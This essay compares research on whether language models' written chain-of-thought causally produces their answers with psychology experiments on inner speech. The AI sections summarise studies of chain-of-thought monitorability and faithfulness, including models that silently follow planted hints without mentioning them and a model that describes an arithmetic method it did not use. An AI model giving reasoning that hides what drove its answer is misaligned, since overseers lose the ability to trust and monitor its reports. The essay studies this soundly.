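# Is a language model's written reasoning doing the work? The evidence set beside research on human inner speech

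## What would it mean for written reasoning to do the work?

Chain-of-thought, or written reasoning, is the text that a language model writes after reading a question and before giving its final answer. Given a geometry problem, a model may write down a theorem, then some squares and a square root, then a sum, before giving the final number. Models that write this way often do better on hard problems, and researchers disagree about why. The model may work out the answer in the text, or it may get the answer by other means and write text that plays no part in finding it, like a student who copies a neighbour's answer and then fills in the working.

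This question matters because people treat the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. It classed 217 of them as basing a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, it runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack.

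At first, people got models to write out reasoning by asking for it. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to do this at length, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training scores the final answer and largely leaves the reasoning ungraded, so the text changes mainly in ways that help the model get answers right. That is some reason to expect a reasoning model's text to be useful, but not much reason to expect every line to be, since grading only the answers does not penalize sentences that contribute nothing.

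Psychologists ask a similar question about inner speech, which is silently talking to oneself in a natural language. Many people notice it when they add up a bill or rehearse a phone number. It might be part of how they do the sum, or it might only describe what they are doing. One way to find out is to interfere with it, most often by articulatory suppression, in which people repeat a syllable or word while they do the task. Models are easier to test in one respect, because experimenters can delete, corrupt or replace the written reasoning itself, which nobody can do with a person's inner speech.

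### Why writing could help at all

Within a single forward pass, results move up the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. Korbak and colleagues explain that a model can get a result computed in a high layer to a lower layer that needs it only by writing a token, which the next pass reads in at the bottom. They compare the text to working memory.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the limit by counting the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can carry out one after another before a readable token appears. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long. The formula is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text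 adds only 20 operations. The model does an enormous number of other operations in parallel, but these don't help with a task in which each step depends on the one before. Writing does help, because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers, and theorists have shown that the extra passes make this kind of model strictly more powerful.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends text through one block of its layers several times before it writes a token, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, but does not by itself suppress the visible reasoning, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes. Kahn therefore overstates the effect in writing that this kind of looping creates no readable chain of thought. The added computation also seems modest. Sheffield,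 Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They find that among open-weight models this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

The amount that models can do within that depth has grown fast. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that models are becoming much smarter even without any verbalized reasoning, and Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's impression that Astra can solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". Fixed depth is therefore a reason why text could matter, but it doesn't establish that a given model needs text for a given problem.

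### Two routes to an answer

Barez and colleagues give a typical written solution for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It first finds the missing side, using 5² + 12² = 25 + 144 = 169 and √169 = 13, and then adds the three sides, 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. If the text does the work, the forward pass that produces "30" depends on the "13" already written, and the pass that produced "13" depended on the "169". In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) write this route as P → C → A, from prompt through chain-of-thought to answer.

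A model could also solve the same problem by a much shorter route, P → A. The triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is a common textbook example, and a model trained on it often enough could produce "30" in the first forward pass, from the question alone.

A model could get 30 from the question alone and still write out all the steps. The transcript would be word for word the same as if the model had used the steps to reach the answer, so a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart. The question and the written steps can also both contribute to the final token.

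There is evidence that a model can do arithmetic without written steps and then describe a method it didn't use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. By Barez and colleagues' account, the model combined a kind of lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with features that calculate the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This description came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce it. The case therefore leaves open whether text written before an answer helps produce that answer.

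### Three things "necessary" can mean

People who say that a model needs its written reasoning may have any of these in mind:

1. Strict necessity: the task cannot be done without the text.
2. Practical need: this model does worse on the task without the text.
3. Actual use: on this occasion, the text contributed to the answer.

To establish that written reasoning is strictly necessary for a given architecture and task, someone has to show that the task requires more sequential steps than the stack allows. This is hard for any task of practical interest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give only an upper bound of 11,662 steps for Gemma 3 27B, and finding the true minimum is likely to be intractable. The triangle problem requires far fewer steps than this limit.

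Practical need is much easier to measure, and it varies widely. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, define it as a model's accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. On multi-digit multiplication, the gap was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5 and never more than 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of their eleven models solved a set of logic puzzles without written reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b had a strong need for it, as did OLMo3-32B on the harder levels. Whether multiplication "requires" chain-of-thought therefore depends on the model.

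Whether the text is doing the work depends on actual use, which is a claim about one answer. Jia and colleagues define the text as necessary when the answer depends causally on it, so that disturbing the text would change the answer. They add that establishing this requires an intervention, because a transcript alone can't show it.

If strict necessity holds and the model reliably gets such problems right, then practical need and actual use both follow. Neither of those implies strict necessity, and neither implies the other. A model might do worse without text on average and still have answered this particular question directly. It might also use text it doesn't need, as a person who could add 36 and 59 mentally may do it on paper and take the answer from there. The models that Dhoot and colleagues tested often wrote out calculations they could have done in a single pass, but the experiment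 was not designed to determine whether the written version then fed into the answer.

Even if a model could not do a task without its written reasoning, that would show only that some of the text matters. Korbak and colleagues note that on a hard enough task the model must use something in the text, but other relevant reasoning may never appear there. A model can also need the text without following every step in it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates tests of whether a model needs its reasoning, which stop it early or remove steps, from tests that plant an error and check whether the rest of the reasoning follows the error. A model might need the space to calculate and still recover from a wrong number in the middle. Barez and colleagues describe such a case, in which a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, later uses 13 without comment, and gets the perimeter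 right.

### Use is one thing, honest report another

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. The steps must be causally relevant, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, whereas in a rationalisation it would depend on some other motive. The reasoning must be complete, meaning it discloses every factor critical to the conclusion, though not every internal computation. And it should be sound, meaning it follows proper standards such as logic. They are slightly inconsistent about soundness, which they call "not a strict requirement" because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but which they also include among the jointly necessary conditions.

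Relevance and dependence are about whether the text helps produce the answer, while completeness is about whether it tells the reader everything important. Text can easily help produce an answer and still be incomplete. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", an example from Barez and colleagues. A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, and answer 32. If the final answer comes from that last step, the text has determined the answer but left out the source of the error. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions because they are unaware of what really influenced them.

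The best-known experiments on written reasoning test this kind of honesty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six types of hint to plant answers in the prompts of multiple-choice questions, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

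Those figures vary with the set-up. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the same DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. The figures also depend on how much work the hint requires. All eleven of the newer models that Dhoot and colleagues tested followed simple hints more often than chance, frequently without saying so. When the models had to calculate what the hint recommended, silent following dropped to near chance for most of them. This fits the idea that a model has to write out a calculation that is too big for one pass, although Dhoot and colleagues concede that some models may have been less inclined to take a hint once they had to reason about it openly.

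Does a silent text mean an idle text? Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it doesn't, and that hint tests can therefore overstate the problem. Any written account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out. They also measured the two routes directly. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives to the planted answer after reading question x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the hint added and the reasoning that the model wrote in response to it. Averaged over many questions, the effects are:

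- direct effect: p(x′, c) − p(x, c), which adds the hint and keeps the old reasoning;
- effect through the text: p(x, c′) − p(x, c), which leaves the hint out and swaps in the reasoning written under its influence.

They used only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, its effect through the text was reliably above zero for all three small models in their main experiment, on all three sets of questions. So the hint worked partly through the text, even without being mentioned there.

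This is a good reason not to read 25% as the share of reasoning that matters, but it is weaker evidence that the *steps* matter. Zaman and Srivastava observe that the reasoning sometimes states an answer outright, and pasting in a passage that ends by choosing option B would presumably make B more likely whatever came before. They also argue that a model is more likely to acknowledge a hint at least once if it gets more attempts. With 16 samples, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. But a reader normally gets one transcript, and for the two less conspicuous kinds of hint the small models barely improved with more attempts. The program they used to detect mentions was also poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though their comparisons with other faithfulness tests held up on a stricter subset of the data.

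A result from Jia and colleagues suggests that a model that more often reports what influenced its answers doesn't necessarily rely more on its written reasoning. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so only 54.3% of the time. Jia and colleagues expected Qwen3-8B to rely more on its reasoning. Yet when they blocked each model's access to its own reasoning at the moment of answering, Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than the other model's. They attributed this to a bias in the measure, and a different measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning tokens, gave the order they expected. They may be right, but they also hold that disclosing an influence and depending on the text are logically independent. If so, Qwen3-8B may in fact rely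 less on its reasoning, even though it reports the hints more often.

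## Does blocking inner speech make people worse at mental tasks?

Psychologists try to block inner speech in dual-task experiments, in which people do a main task, such as a list of sums, together with a second task. If the second task uses language and people get worse at the main one, that is some evidence that they normally use language for the main one too. One such second task is articulatory suppression, in which people repeat a syllable or word. What they repeat varies between experiments. For task-switching experiments alone, Gaillard (2012) lists "the", "da", the letters a-b-c, the word "Tuesday", the days of the week and the months of the year.

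The technique rests on the theory that people keep words in short-term memory with a "phonological loop", which consists of a store of speech sounds and a process of silent articulation that keeps refreshing it. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, give the example of someone who gets a security code by text message and has to remember it for a few seconds to complete a payment. Most people would repeat the code to themselves. Saying "the" over and over occupies the same system for producing speech, so the code is harder to remember.

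There is decent evidence that suppression interferes with silent articulation in particular. People usually find it harder to remember a written list of items that sound alike, such as B, V and G, than a list of items that don't. This suggests that they turn the letters into sounds. De Livio and colleagues report that under suppression, the difference typically disappears for written lists but often persists for lists that people hear. The theory predicts this because heard speech enters the store directly, whereas written letters must first be silently articulated.

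### Why the comparison is with tapping a foot

Doing two things at once is hard even if neither involves language. Suppose someone takes 60 seconds to do a list of sums, and 75 seconds when repeating "the" throughout. The extra 15 seconds might come from losing inner speech, or just from keeping a second activity going.

De Livio and colleagues therefore endorse the recommendation in Emerson and Miyake's *The role of inner speech in task switching* (2003) that experimenters compare suppression with another second task as well as with doing the sums undisturbed. The other task is usually tapping a foot or a finger in a steady rhythm. If the same person takes 66 seconds while tapping, then 6 of the 15 extra seconds come from doing any second task, and at most 9 come from losing inner speech.

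The subtraction only works if tapping is about as demanding as repeating the word. Someone who has to say "ba-be-bi-bo-bu" twice a second is probably working harder than someone who taps once a second, and part of the 9 seconds could reflect that extra effort. De Livio and colleagues point out that the demands of suppression depend on the rate of repetition, the length of the sequence and whether people must hold it in memory. Experimenters can match the rhythm of the two tasks fairly easily, but the tasks may still require different amounts of effort.

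Another safeguard is to use two versions of the main task, only one of which should need inner speech. If suppression harms both versions equally, distraction alone may explain the harm, but that explanation is less likely if only one version suffers. The best experiments on this question, which study switching between tasks, use both safeguards.

### Switching between adding and subtracting

Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam (2001), in *Working memory and the control of action*, ran seven experiments in which people worked through lists of simple sums. In some lists people did the same operation throughout, and in others they alternated between adding and subtracting. The alternating lists took longer. The extra time is a switching cost:

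switching cost = time for an alternating list − time for a list with one operation

Baddeley and colleagues then had people do a second task while working through the lists. Tasks that demanded general attention and planning made people worse on both kinds of list. Articulatory suppression mainly made them worse on the alternating lists. So people could add or subtract about as well as usual while repeating a word, but had trouble keeping up the alternation.

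Emerson and Miyake ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, suppression greatly increased the switching cost. In the others, they varied what people had to do to see whether the effect of suppression changed. Neither the difficulty of the tasks nor the number of tasks people switched between made a difference. The difficulty result suggests that suppression doesn't increase the switching cost just because alternating lists are harder than single-operation lists. If it did, harder sums should have increased the effect too.

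Suppressing inner speech had less effect when the page showed which operation came next. In *Inner Speech sustains Predictable Task Switching* (Laurent, Millot and colleagues, 2016), people worked through paper lists of numbers while being timed with a stopwatch. In some conditions, a colour or a symbol next to each number indicated the operation. Plus and minus signs reduced the effect of suppression more than colours did. With these signs on the page, switching between operations took little extra time even for people who couldn't talk to themselves.

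Emerson and Miyake conclude that people use inner speech here to cue themselves. Someone who has just added has to remember to subtract next, and can do so by silently saying "minus". A printed minus sign provides the same reminder, so the silent word becomes unnecessary. A colour helps less because the person still has to remember that, say, red means subtract.

The same team found the same pattern in a different task in *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals* (Miyake, Emerson and colleagues, 2004). The tasks came in a random order, and a cue announced each one. Suppression increased the switching cost when the cue was only a letter, which people presumably had to expand into the word themselves, but not when the cue was a whole word that named the task.

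These experiments show that inner speech can play a limited role even when people use it. Participants used it to keep track of what to do next, but it helped little with the arithmetic itself and was easy to replace.

In a later study, *The Role of the Phonological Loop in Task Switching Performance*, Saeki and Saito had people do each of two tasks twice before switching (AABB). People were slower and made more mistakes under suppression than when they tapped a foot or did only the main tasks, which suggests that the effect isn't just distraction. But *The phonological loop in task alternation and task repetition* proposes that inner speech may mainly help people *repeat* a task, by keeping its rules active from one trial to the next. If so, suppression should slow the repeats and shrink the gap between repeating and switching. The first of its three experiments supported that prediction.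 This account and Emerson and Miyake's both give inner speech a role but differ on which trials it helps with, so counting the experiments that found an effect can't show which account is right.

Laurent and colleagues tried to measure inner speech instead of blocking it. They put electrodes on the skin over the throat muscles, which can be active when people talk silently, and had 32 students add 3 to two-digit numbers, subtract 3, or alternate between the two. Alternating increased the muscle signal by 2.20 millivolt-milliseconds without plus and minus signs, but by only 1.07 with them.

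This fits the idea of self-cueing, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure adds up muscle activity over a person's whole response time, so slower responses increase it. In the second experiment, with 23 students and an AABB pattern, the average signal was 10.0 when the students did one task throughout, 11.6 when they repeated a task within a mixed list, and 11.9 when they switched. The average response times were 2,167, 2,498 and 2,662 milliseconds. Dividing each signal by its response time in seconds gives nearly constant values of 4.6, 4.6 and 4.5 microvolts. The students' throat muscles were active for longer on the harder trials but apparently not more strongly. The signs also made no difference in this experiment. Even a perfect recording of inner speech would show only that people talk to themselves during a task, not whether this helps them, so the blocking experiments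 remain the better evidence.

### What 101 papers add up to

*Verbal interference paradigms* (Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan, 2023) reviewed 101 papers that used verbal interference on adults. Each paper had to include a control, either a non-verbal second task or a different main task. The counts below are for the simplest kind of interference, in which people repeat a syllable or a word.

| Main task | Cases in which repeating a syllable or word had an effect |
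|---|---|
| Task switching | 16 of 16 |
| Mental arithmetic | 4 of 4 |
| Memory | 10 of 12 |
| Verbal reasoning | 4 of 8 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 3 of 9, or 2 of 12 |

The last row has two entries because the review's table and its text disagree. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion much, because effects are uncommon by either count.

Nedergaard and colleagues think that inner speech helps memory mostly when the things to remember are easy to name. A person can remember a picture of a key by saying "key", but there is no obvious word for an irregular blob. They also suggest that people can use inner speech to keep track of intermediate results in mental arithmetic.

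People could still add and subtract quite well under suppression, probably because adding a small number leaves very little to remember. Fürst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate Roles for Executive and Phonological Components of Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic*, had people add pairs of three-digit numbers, which requires some storage. Suppression made people worse when the numbers appeared only briefly, but not when they stayed in view. As with the plus and minus signs, inner speech mattered when people had to remember something they couldn't look up.

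Suppression affected verbal reasoning in only half the cases. This is surprising because these tasks include judging whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, where one would expect people to think in words if they do so anywhere. Perhaps people can work out the answer by picturing the situation, or perhaps they don't need to rehearse premises that are printed in front of them. Or suppression might block only the silent *pronouncing* of words and leave people free to use their meanings. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

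The figures in the table are vote counts. Each case counts as a yes or a no, regardless of the number of participants or the size of the effect. Nobody has pooled the effect sizes, so the table does not rank tasks by how much people need language for them, and 10 of 12 for memory does not mean a bigger effect than 4 of 8 for verbal reasoning. A "no" may also come from an experiment that was too small to detect an effect.

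Even the perfect score for task switching calls for some caution. Experimenters commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If all 16 experiments had that chance, they would all succeed less than 3% of the time, because 0.8¹⁶ is about 0.03. Either the effect is so large that ordinary experiments rarely miss it, which is quite possible, or some unsuccessful experiments were never published. For mental arithmetic, there are too few experiments to draw a firm conclusion. Even if only half of such experiments found an effect, four out of four would do so one time in 16.

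### Shapes, rooms and other people's beliefs

Inner speech seems to matter less for tasks that depend on visual detail. In a typical non-verbal reasoning test, people look at a grid of abstract shapes and choose the shape that completes the pattern. Nedergaard and colleagues found little evidence that people need language for this kind of reasoning, particularly when the shapes are hard to name. They were also unconvinced that people need language for navigation or for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A striking early result in each of those two fields had suggested that language was essential.

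The early result on navigation came from Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*. They hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room, turned the participants around to disorient them, and asked them to find it. The room's shape narrowed the search to two diagonally opposite corners, which both had, for example, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. One wall was a different colour, which was enough to tell the two corners apart.

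Adults normally combined the shape and the colour and went to the correct corner. When they had to repeat recorded speech aloud as they heard it, which psychologists call shadowing, they often went to the opposite corner, as young children do. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people use language to combine the two kinds of information, roughly by forming a phrase like "left of the blue wall". This would mean that language makes possible a thought people couldn't otherwise have.

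The original result did not hold up well. In *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) reproduced it only when they did not tell people explicitly what the task would be. With clear instructions, people used the coloured wall despite shadowing speech. A spatial second task interfered with using the wall at least as much as shadowing did, so the interference was not specific to language. In a larger room, neither second task interfered. If people can combine shape and colour there while shadowing speech, they don't need inner speech to do it.

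Newton and de Villiers (2007) found a similar effect on theory of mind in *Thinking While Talking*. They tested whether adults could reason about false beliefs, for instance by predicting where someone will look for an object that was moved without that person's knowledge. Adults failed when they shadowed speech (repeated it aloud as they heard it) but not when they tapped along to a rhythm. Newton and de Villiers took this to mean that reasoning about false beliefs requires language.

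Dungan and Saxe (2012), in *Matched False-Belief Performance During Verbal and Nonverbal Interference*, suspected that the shadowing had just been harder than the tapping. They chose a verbal and a non-verbal task that interfered equally with people's memory for locations, and found that people reasoned about false beliefs equally well during both. The earlier experiment's result therefore seems to have come from a difference in difficulty, even though the experiment included a non-verbal control.

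The later experiments undermine the claim that adults can't do these things when they can't talk to themselves. But children may well need language to acquire these abilities, and adults may sometimes talk themselves through a route.

### When people do better without words

Nedergaard and colleagues also found cases in which blocking inner speech with verbal interference improved people's performance or made them faster, which suggests that inner speech does not always help.

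Greater speed is hard to interpret, because a person who can't talk a problem through may answer sooner by skipping a check. The improvements are more informative. In *Verbal Recoding of Visual Stimuli Impairs Mental Image Transformations* (Brandimonte, Hitch and Bishop, 1992), people memorized pictures and later manipulated them in their imagination. When the pictures had obvious names, people who had repeated a syllable while memorizing them did better afterwards. Presumably the others had named each picture and then relied partly on the name, which doesn't help with rotating the image.

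Adding language instead of blocking it has a related effect, called verbal overshadowing, in which describing something in words worsens later memory for it. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them write a description of the robber's face. Of these, 38% later picked the right man from a set of photographs, compared with 64% of those who did something unrelated.

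The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. In Alogna and colleagues' 2014 replication across many laboratories, describing the robber 20 minutes after the video, shortly before seeing the photographs, lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Describing him straight after the video and then waiting lowered it by only about 4 points.

One explanation is that people remember their own description instead of the face, and words are too coarse to distinguish one face from several similar ones. Whatever the mechanism, using words can make people do worse at a task, and written reasoning can do the same to language models on some tasks. An experiment that measures only whether blocking inner speech lowers performance will therefore miss cases where inner speech affects the result by making it worse.

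### How well does suppression block inner speech?

The experiments on rooms and beliefs show what can go wrong when the control task is too easy. Results can also be hard to interpret when the verbal task involves much more than language. Gervasi, Mazzuca and colleagues note in *Interfering with inner speech during action encoding impacts their execution* that the Nedergaard review found only two studies on the control of movement. Both used the Stroop test, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to resist reading the word. The test interfered with physical performance more than a visual memory task did, but it mainly tests self-restraint, which could explain the extra interference.

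Experimenters also often can't be sure that people are doing the second task. They can hear when someone stops repeating a syllable aloud, but they can't check if the person was told to mouth it or say it silently, as in some of the studies that De Livio and colleagues reviewed. A participant could pause at difficult moments to use inner speech, and suppression would then appear to have no effect. Or a participant could concentrate on keeping the rhythm and neglect the main task, which would make inner speech look more important than it is.

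De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 studies, mostly from the past decade, and found hardly any agreement on procedure. Participants repeated syllables, words or numbers, such as "la", "December" or "753". They did so aloud, in a whisper or silently, at a fixed pace or their own. Studies rarely used a metronome to help them keep time, and a metronome adds a sound of its own. Most studies did not explain their choice of word, and several did not report which language it was in or whether it was the participants' native language.

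These choices could well matter, because a real word such as "Monday" may bring its meaning to mind, which "ta" does not, and a long word takes more planning to say than a short one. But De Livio and colleagues found no study that had tested whether long and short words interfere differently. They call this a "garden of forking paths", a statistician's phrase for having so many defensible ways to run a study that one of them is likely to produce a positive result. They do not show that this has distorted the findings, and studies have found the task-switching effect with "the", "a-b-c" and the days of the week. Still, the variety makes mixed results harder to interpret. In verbal reasoning, for example, some of the disagreement might come from differences in the suppression and not in the reasoning.

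Researchers report the details of suppression least thoroughly when they use it only as a precaution. Those who study visual memory often have people repeat a word so that they can't remember the pictures by naming them. De Livio and colleagues found that such studies frequently leave out these details, although their conclusions depend on the suppression having worked.

A more basic doubt is whether suppression blocks inner speech. On one view, which De Livio and colleagues call motor simulation, inner speech is a kind of silent speaking, so keeping the mouth busy should disrupt it. On the "abstraction view", inner speech includes only the early stages of speech production, before articulation, and can be much more condensed than speech aloud. People might then keep thinking in words while saying "the, the, the". Recordings of muscle activity, which are meant to decide between these views,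 have been inconsistent. Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel (2022), in *What is the interference in “verbal interference”?*, discuss the same problem for experiments in which people repeat nonsense syllables from memory or from a recording.

This doubt weakens the negative results more than the positive ones. If suppression makes people worse than a well-matched control task does, they were probably using inner speech, even if some of it survived. If suppression has no effect, it may have blocked the wrong part of language, or the person may be among those who report little inner speech. So the 16 positive results on task switching are stronger evidence that inner speech helps with task switching than the negative results on visual reasoning are that it doesn't help with visual reasoning.

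### Language that works before the test begins

An experiment can also miss an effect by blocking speech at the wrong time. Banks and Connell (2024), as summarized by Gervasi and colleagues, had people watch a video of someone building a wooden birdhouse and then build one themselves. Some repeated a syllable or word while both watching and building, and others only while building. Only the first group did worse. In a second experiment, with several Lego models, suppression again made people worse if they did it while watching, but not while building. A third experiment compared suppression with listening for sounds, and only suppression made people worse.

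If Banks and Connell had blocked speech only during the building, they would have concluded that language plays no part in the task. It seems more likely that people put the steps into words as they watched, perhaps labelling each one, and that their memory of the steps no longer depended on silent speech by the time they started building. The same could be true of many tasks in the Nedergaard review. An adult who solves a puzzle while repeating "the" may be using a method they first learned in words.

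Gervasi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with meaningless movements, which are harder to label. They had 104 Italian adults watch videos of a hand moving, lifting and flipping a wooden cylinder in a certain order. While watching, half of them said "sa", Italian for "knows", twice a second, and the other half tapped a finger at the same rate. An experimenter monitored both groups for pauses and changes of rhythm. Everyone then performed the movements with no second task. The experiment was careful in its choice of control and its monitoring.

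Its results are less clear than its abstract, where Gervasi and colleagues write that they confirmed their hypotheses. The suppression group made more mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.234). The group's average score for movement quality was 3.34 out of 5, against 3.57 for the tapping group, and this difference was not significant either (p = 0.451). In an additional analysis that Gervasi and colleagues describe as exploratory, the suppression group's median score was significantly lower (p = 0.001).

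That last figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The test compares every score in one group with every score in the other and counts how often one is higher. With 52 people in each group and one score per person, the count could not exceed 52 × 52 = 2,704. Gervasi and colleagues report a count of 1,508,694, so they must have entered each trial separately. Each person performed the movements 50 times, and someone who had learned them wrongly would get them wrong repeatedly. Treating those repetitions as independent evidence makes chance differences between the two groups look significant.

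However, Gervasi and colleagues excluded anyone who never performed a movement correctly from these comparisons, and they expected most of those people to be in the suppression group. If they were right, the comparisons leave out the people whom suppression harmed most, and the small differences understate its effect. There is fairly good evidence that inner speech helps people learn to assemble birdhouses and Lego, where each step is easy to name, but so far little evidence that it helps them learn sequences of movements that have no names.

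## How often do people think in words, and can they manage without?

Experiments that block inner speech show what happens when people lose it for a few minutes, but not how often they normally use it or how well people manage if they never had much of it. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) note in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* that researchers have often assumed inner speech is universal. These researchers were probably generalizing from their own experience. In Nedergaard and Lupyan's survey, people who reported more inner speech also thought it was more common in others.

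### Catching people at a random moment

Descriptive Experience Sampling is an attempt to find out what people experience without relying on their general beliefs about themselves. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, describe how it works:

1. A participant carries a beeper through an ordinary day. It sounds at random moments, about six times.
2. At each beep, the participant jots down whatever was in their experience in the last instant before the sound.
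3. Within 24 hours, trained interviewers go through each of those moments with the participant and try to establish exactly what was there.
4. They repeat the whole cycle on several more days, typically three to eight.

The beeps are random so that neither the interviewer nor the participant can choose a moment that suits a theory. The interviewers also don't say they are interested in inner speech, or in anything else, because they think people would then report too much of it.

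The repetition trains participants, since most people are bad at describing their inner experience on the first day. Hurlburt and colleagues reconstruct a typical first interview, in which a participant initially describes what she was doing as "saying to myself". When asked for details, she can't give any. She changes her description to "thinking that", then to what she would have been saying, and finally says she doesn't know. The interviewers want her to notice more at the next beep, and they don't try to settle whether this moment contained inner speech.

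The best-known figures for how often people use inner speech come from Heavey and Hurlburt's *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008). They gave 407 students at a large American university a questionnaire on psychological symptoms, then randomly picked three students from each of ten score bands. They collected about ten moments of experience from each of these 30 students. Inner speech was present in 26% of all the moments, but the share for individual students ranged from 0% to 75%, and five students had none in their sampled moments.

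The same study found four other common forms of experience. Inner seeing, or having a mental picture, was present in 34% of the moments, and feelings were present in 26%. Sensory awareness, which is attention to a sensation for its own sake, such as the coldness of a glass, was present in 22%. Unsymbolized thinking, Hurlburt's term for having a definite thought without any words or images, was also present in 22%. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) give the example of a woman wondering whether a friend would turn up in his car or his pickup truck. She was sure she was thinking this, but she had no words for it in mind and no picture of either vehicle. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one moment can contain several forms.

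Probably fewer than five in 30 people never talk to themselves. Ten moments is a small sample, and someone who uses inner speech a tenth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of using none in all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). But if all 30 students had used inner speech 26% of the time, only one or two should have had none. So people do differ in how often they use it, even though a score of zero doesn't show that someone lacks inner speech altogether. Hurlburt and colleagues also describe a woman who was talking to herself at 17 of 18 beeps, and a later sample of 21 people in which six had no inner speech.

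These frequencies come from random moments of the day, many of which people spend eating, driving or watching television. People may talk to themselves much more than a quarter of the time while doing sums or memorizing a list, but the method wasn't designed to measure inner speech during particular tasks.

Hurlburt and colleagues open with six typical cases of what people say to themselves. A driver notices a new restaurant and silently exclaims "Thai food!" A woman looks at her foot and silently remarks that her little toe is ugly. Another person silently yells at the sirens on a police show. Only one of the six, a man rehearsing how to turn down a friend's invitation, is clearly working something out. The others are commenting on something they have already noticed or felt. Six examples can't show how often people use inner speech to reason, but they do count against picturing it as a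 running chain of reasoning.

The words also don't always lead to what the person does next. One participant, while waiting for her turn in a conversation, was silently saying "Let's go to Burger King", but then said aloud "Let's go to KFC". She had no sense of having changed her mind, and noticed the mismatch only a few seconds later. Cases like this are apparently uncommon, as most speech aloud has no silent rehearsal. Still, her verbal thought didn't determine her answer, even though it came just before it and was about the same subject.

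### Why questionnaires give much higher figures

People report much more inner speech on questionnaires than when their experience is sampled. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, used both methods with the same participants, who averaged about 70% on the questionnaires and under 20% when sampled. Hurlburt and colleagues call the two sets of estimates "irreconcilably discrepant" and recommend caution with questionnaires.

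One reason to trust the sampling over the questionnaires is that inner speech is fleeting, so people have little opportunity to learn how often they use it. They remember the times they noticed themselves talking, and someone who thinks of thought as inner speech may count every thought. The first-day interviews fit this explanation, since a participant who says "I was saying to myself" before anyone has asked for details would presumably also report inner speech on a questionnaire.

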